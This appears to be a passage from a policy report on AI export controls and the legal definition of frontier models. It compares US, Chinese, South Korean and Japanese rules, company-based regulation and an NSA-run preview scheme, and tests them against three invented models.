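The letter may also have influenced companies that never received one. Ten days before acting against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The scheme is less voluntary than it looks because, as Kessler later told Congress, companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

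Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block releases, but it wants a process set by statute and based on technical facts. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes an October 2026 draft that would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of harm on roughly the scale that California's SB 53 counts as catastrophic. On Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak, Fable 5 would have fallen far short of that standard. The draft reportedly bars "any other" department from suspending models, so it may not clearly stop Commerce from sending another export letter.

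### China's October 2026 proposals

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a company would need a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its weights and source code, if the model met any one of three conditions:

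- Training used at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- The model ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities when the company exports it.

The first condition would have little immediate effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates from Epoch AI that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, and that the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10^25. But four Chinese models had more than 2 trillion parameters. One was Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones. By the usual formula, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, but the model meets the parameter condition regardless of how long it is trained.

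The top-ten condition would adjust as the field advances, like the moving threshold that Kumar and Manning tried, but it would be hard to apply because the draft does not specify which ranking to use. The draft's measures also include how much people use a model, so a popular but weaker model could qualify.

The draft would also ban exports of certain technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure or defence systems. Tools that find software vulnerabilities, which defenders also need, would require a licence if they met certain benchmarks, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains. The commerce ministry said the controls were meant to prevent misuse by non-state groups and others, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft list falls under China's law on trade in technology,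 not its separate rules on dual-use items.

Foreigners could still use a restricted Chinese model through an API without an export licence. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company using its own servers there might get a licence automatically. The American letter treated API access as an export.

| Control | What it covers | Published weights | Use through an API | Status in early December 2026 |
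|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 (US, January 2025) | Weights of models above 10^26 operations | Exempt | Not covered | Rescission announced in May 2025 |
| Letter to Anthropic (US, June 2026) | Two named models | Neither model had any | Needed a licence for foreign users | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
| Announcement 48 (China, October 2026) | Core technology of models meeting any of three tests, among other AI technologies | Exempt once public | Exempt for restricted models | Proposal, with registration already required |

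China's exemption for published weights clearly covers models that are already public, but it is less clear whether a company would need a licence to publish new weights for the first time. The ministry offers automatic licences for open-source technology, which would hardly be necessary if every new release were exempt.

The licensing rules were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Since 16 October, though, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Exports include licensing the technology for use abroad or selling control of it to a foreign owner.

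### Can export law make a model safer at home?

Even with better procedures, export law would govern only transfers abroad and to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have obeyed Lutnick's letter and kept serving Americans, including any American criminal who knew how to bypass Fable's safeguards.

A developer that trains and tests a dangerous model in the United States, with American staff, might export nothing. An export licence would not make it isolate its tests properly or report an escape. Export law also does little to control published weights, even though their developer cannot monitor or withdraw them. Export controls therefore apply mainly to closed models, and a foreigner who loses access to one may be able to download an open model with similar abilities. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier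 AI from spreading and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home.

Supporters can answer that even a short delay gives defenders time to fix their software. They can also point out that the June letter improved safety at home, because the filters Anthropic added before Fable's return apply to Americans as well as foreigners. But Anthropic agreed to the filters in a private negotiation. The export rules do not require them, and a competitor that never receives a letter has no duty under those rules to add them.

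## How can a law combine general and specific terms?

A law can attach light duties to a broad term such as "AI system", keep expensive duties for a narrower group of models or companies, and let officials change what that group includes. South Korea's AI Basic Act roughly follows this pattern. China, Japan and the United States have tried other designs, and two American scholars would regulate companies instead of models. Each design misses some dangerous models or covers some harmless ones. Small open-weight models distilled from larger ones are the hardest to cover.

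### Why legislators like general terms

Fraud is a crime whether the swindler uses a letter, a telephone or a chatbot, so legislators did not have to rewrite fraud law when chatbots arrived. Lawyers call this kind of rule technology-neutral.

The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops pointed out in 2006 that people use the phrase "technology-neutral" for several different aims. They may want the law to treat the same conduct alike online and offline, to avoid favouring one technology over its competitors, or to stay useful for a long time. By these standards "AI system" is only partly neutral. It covers many kinds of AI, but a hiring tool that scores applicants with AI can be subject to requirements that don't apply to a tool doing the same job with fixed rules. In 2007 the British scholar Chris Reed similarly distinguished laws that apply whatever technology is used, such as fraud law, from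 laws that regulate one technology but leave companies free to choose how to build it.

American export controls on supercomputers show how quickly a numerical threshold can go out of date. In the 1990s, officials defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, commercial computers improved so fast that the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

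General terms are also harder to evade. A developer can stay under a threshold of 10^26 operations by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^25, but any chatbot it sells is still an AI system.

General wording can still fail. The EU's 2021 proposal was about "AI systems" but missed large language models because the drafters assumed that every system had an intended purpose. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, has argued that neutral drafting cannot prevent such failures entirely, since drafters can't foresee everything that later technology will make possible.

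### What specific terms add

A specific term lets a company know in advance whether a law applies to it. Jonas Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) sets out requirements for legal definitions. A definition should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive, and people should be able to decide clearly and easily whether a case falls under it. EU regulations must also respect proportionality and legal certainty. Schuett concluded that no definition of "artificial intelligence" met these requirements, and recommended that legislators name the designs, uses or capabilities that create a risk.

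These tests can conflict. A compute threshold is easy to apply but misses some dangerous models. A definition based on dangerous capabilities fits the law's purpose better but is hard to apply early. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, note that capabilities can appear unpredictably during training, so it makes little sense for duties that apply before training to depend on them.

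A legislature must separately decide how specific the duties should be. Schuett and colleagues compare a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, which is a rule, with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, which is a principle. Rules give more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and can encourage companies to comply only superficially. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, and adding rules as regulators learn more.

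This advice assumes, among other things, that frontier developers can handle legal uncertainty. OpenAI or Google can pay lawyers to work out what a vague duty means, while a start-up with ten employees often can't. This is a good reason to combine a precise scope with broad duties, so that only a few large companies have to interpret them. California's SB 53 does something similar. It defines frontier models by a numerical threshold but lets each large developer write its own safety framework.

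### South Korea: a general law with a compute tier

South Korea's act took effect on 22 January 2026. IAPP describes three sets of duties: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and broader governance for high-impact systems in sensitive fields. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists student assessment in schools among the high-impact uses.

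Korea's legislature left the compute threshold for the safety duties to a presidential decree, which the government can amend without a new act. Ministry notices below the decree specify what companies must document and when to file it, and guidelines below the notices provide checklists and examples. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the guidelines are not binding. This layering is the best feature of the law's design, because the parts most likely to go out of date are the easiest to change.

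The decree combines several conditions. A system must have used at least 10^26 operations in training, and according to the law firm ZwillGen it must meet all the other criteria too, including using state-of-the-art technology. The US government's International Trade Administration adds a potential broad impact on fundamental rights. (Some English summaries wrongly give the threshold in operations "per second".)

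Because a system must meet every condition, the extra criteria can only narrow the category, and officials can't use them to add a dangerous system below 10^26. Baker Botts' summary of the drafts suggested that officials might designate systems in another way, but Chambers and Partners, a legal publisher, describes a draft decree that required systems to meet both the compute threshold and the ministry's criteria. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the technical thresholds cover only a very limited set of advanced models.

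ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from an American technology think tank, criticises the act for defining AI so broadly that it covers ordinary tools, and for using blunt rules such as labelling and compute thresholds. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* objects that one system could be both "high-performance" and "high-impact" and so have two sets of duties. That overlap is easier to defend, because when a hospital relies on a frontier model, patients need protection from wrong decisions and the public needs protection from misuse of the model.

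A company that disobeys an order to correct a breach faces a fine of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), which would hardly influence a frontier developer.

### China and Japan: general rules without a frontier tier

China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, regulate what a service does. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Providers must use lawful sources of training data, stop illegal content and report it. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical document, providers are to keep at least 2,000 test questions for these assessments.

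An official can check whether the Measures apply by opening a chatbot and asking it something. The official doesn't need to know how many operations the developer used, and a provider can't avoid the rules by training more efficiently. However, the Measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. An attack that escaped from a private test, like the one on Hugging Face, would fall outside them, although China's cybersecurity and criminal laws could still apply. The Measures are also mostly about content, so a service that is good at hacking could still pass its assessment.

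Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 uses an even broader term, "AI-related technology", which covers technology that artificially substitutes for human abilities such as reasoning and judgment. Most of the act is about the government's own work, such as supporting research, training people and preparing a national plan. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the act contains no penalties.

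The vague definition does little harm in Japan because nobody can be fined for misreading it. The act also doesn't need a new threshold whenever training methods improve. It works as long as companies cooperate, but if a developer ignored the government's advice about a dangerous model, officials would have to use another law or ask the legislature for a new one.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. A legislature could, for example, regulate every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year. Banking supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages risk as a whole, without approving each loan.

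A company-based law suits risks that arise inside a company before it releases anything. Managers decide how to isolate a test, who can copy the weights and whether engineers may use an unreleased model to build the next one. The law could govern all these decisions whether or not each model had passed 10^26 operations. It would probably have covered OpenAI's testing before the Hugging Face attack, regardless of how much compute OpenAI had used for the models.

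California's law and the FRONTIER Act only partly adopt this idea, because their size tests apply only to companies that train frontier models. A purely company-based law would remove that condition.

A threshold based on a company's AI research spending could miss some dangers, because they do not always come from rich companies. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to a group advising California, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue that the special problems of foundation models come from the models themselves, while the developers vary considerably. For now, they prefer to combine a compute threshold with other measures. Companies could also hide spending by counting AI research as ordinary product development or paying a partner to do it, so a law would need accounting rules to prevent this.

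### Letting an official decide

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary preview scheme in June 2026, leaves the definition of a "covered frontier model" to an official. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models are covered, in consultation with other officials. The order contains no compute figure and rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence.

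This is the most flexible of the five designs. The NSA can test what a model does, use secret knowledge of real attacks, and raise the standard as ordinary models improve. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to train a model that just passes the test.

The framework gives outsiders almost no notice of which models it covers. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported on 3 August that the framework was finished, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in mid-October that it was still unpublished and that nobody outside could tell which models it covered. A summary from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) refers to a definition of frontier AI from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which the order does not mention. The order does give developers one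 practical remedy, which is to ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends letting federally funded research centres assess the standard, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money.

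How much this matters depends on whether participation is really voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary in name only. If companies can't safely refuse, they have to follow a rule they can't read. If they can, the secrecy does them little harm, but the government may not see the most dangerous models.

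### Three models

Sexton argues that the most pressing task is to capture the most worrying capabilities without holding back development, and that finding the technically correct definition matters less. Three invented models can show how well each design does this:

- The hacking model. A rich AI company trains it with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells access through an API. It is very good at breaking into hospital computers.
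- The distilled model. A small start-up uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train it on a frontier model's answers, then publishes the weights. It hacks almost as well once someone removes its refusals.
- The telecoms model. A large telephone company uses 2 × 10^26 operations and inefficient methods to train a model for customer service. The model is worse at every dangerous task than models that anyone can download for free.

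A law against catastrophic misuse should cover the hacking model and the distilled model but not the telecoms model. But under California's definition, only the telecoms model is a frontier model. The telephone company would also count as a large frontier developer, since it earns far more than $500 million a year.

| Design | Hacking model | Distilled model | Telecoms model |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: compute tier | No safety duties | No safety duties | Probably no safety duties |
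| China: rules by function | Covered if offered to the public | Public services built on it are covered | Covered if offered to the public |
| Japan: promotional law | Covered, but without penalties | Covered, but without penalties | Covered, but without penalties |
| Company-based law | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| US order: NSA decides | Covered if the developer takes part | Covered if the developer takes part | Not covered |

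South Korea's extra criteria help only with the telecoms model, which passes the compute threshold but is well behind the state of the art. An operator offering any of the three in South Korea might still have to tell users they are dealing with generative AI. This duty is sensible for the telecoms model but would do almost nothing to protect against hacking.

The company-based law does well here partly because the rich company owns the hacking model. If the start-up had built that model, a spending test would not cover it. The telephone company has high revenue but spends only a few hundred million dollars on AI, so the result for the telecoms model depends on whether the law measures total revenue or AI spending.

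In theory, the NSA's test fits these three models best, because it measures hacking ability directly. However, it would miss a model that helped people make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

The distilled model is hard to govern under any of these designs because the start-up is small, uses little compute and may never offer a service itself. China's rules would probably cover a company that built a public chatbot on the weights, but not necessarily the start-up. The American scheme could help only if the start-up submitted its model before publication, since a confidential preview would be of no use afterwards.

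### Who updates the definition?

A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General update the definition of a covered "large developer" by regulation from 2027. If he found that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, could cause a catastrophe, he would have had to report this to the legislature rather than extend the law to them himself. Legislators replaced this power with a yearly review by the Department of Technology before they passed the bill.

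The difference matters for disclosures such as Anthropic's in December 2026 about Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The July draft would have let the Attorney General start work on a new definition in 2027, but under the final act only the legislature can adopt one. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* contrasts this with the EU, where the Commission can amend the threshold itself. The center, which is affiliated with ITIF, wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

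In comments that the Institute for Law & AI published in April 2025, Arnold and Bernardo predicted that updating clauses would drop out of California's AI bills unless somebody championed them. They call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", because without it a law can soon stop covering the right models. They also say that the final version of SB 1047 had no updating clause except an adjustment for inflation. That seems wrong, since the bill let a state agency set new compute thresholds from 2027.

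Legislators have reasons to be wary. Frequent changes make it hard for companies to plan, an agency might extend the law far beyond its original aim, and its staff may not know enough to choose a good threshold. Arnold and Bernardo suggest several safeguards:

- reviews at fixed intervals, with a set procedure and time for public comment
- an updater with enough staff, data and access to experts
- a purpose clause that limits future updates, for example to the most advanced models in at least one field or models that substantially increase a named risk

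A purpose clause of this kind would let an agency extend the law to the hacking model but not to every chatbot.

Federal agencies face another obstacle because the Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright* (2024), ended the courts' general practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In 2010, the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small, but the court deferred to the department. Today, a judge would decide which reading was better. An agency interpreting "frontier model" could face the same argument about computing operations instead of horsepower.

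Congress can avoid much of this by expressly authorising an agency to define the term. It would have to word the authorisation carefully, because an agency that could change only the threshold for training operations might be unable to respond when developers moved their computing from training to inference.

General terms can change too, sometimes with wide effects. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains, this changed no statute, and for now the new term means the same as the old one. But the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition and say whether it should replace the existing one. If Congress replaced the existing definition, that could change the scope of every law that borrows it, including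 the FRONTIER Act if it passes in its current form.

### Adding and removing individual models

An updating clause moves the boundary for everyone, so it is poorly suited to dealing with one unusual model. Arnold and Bernardo recommend supplementing thresholds with exemptions, lighter duties for some developers, and separate definitions for separate duties. For example, the telephone company could apply for an exemption after months of harmless use and keep only basic reporting duties.

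A more automatic version could follow American chemicals law, which treats a substance as new, and regulates it more strictly, if it is not on a list that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps. A legislature could define frontier models as those whose risks regulators do not yet understand, and models would leave the category as regulators learned about them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that this would be hard to apply, because somebody would still have to decide when regulators understood a model well enough.

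Exemptions remove harmless models from a law's scope, but a law also needs a way to add dangerous ones. The EU's power to designate a model below its compute threshold would work for the hacking model, because the developer can still add filters or close the API. It would work for the distilled model only if officials learned about that model before the start-up published the weights. A legislature could require a short test for dangerous capabilities before anyone publishes a model trained on a frontier model's answers. Because this specific rule would cover only one technique, it would need updating as soon as developers found another cheap way to copy a model's abilities.
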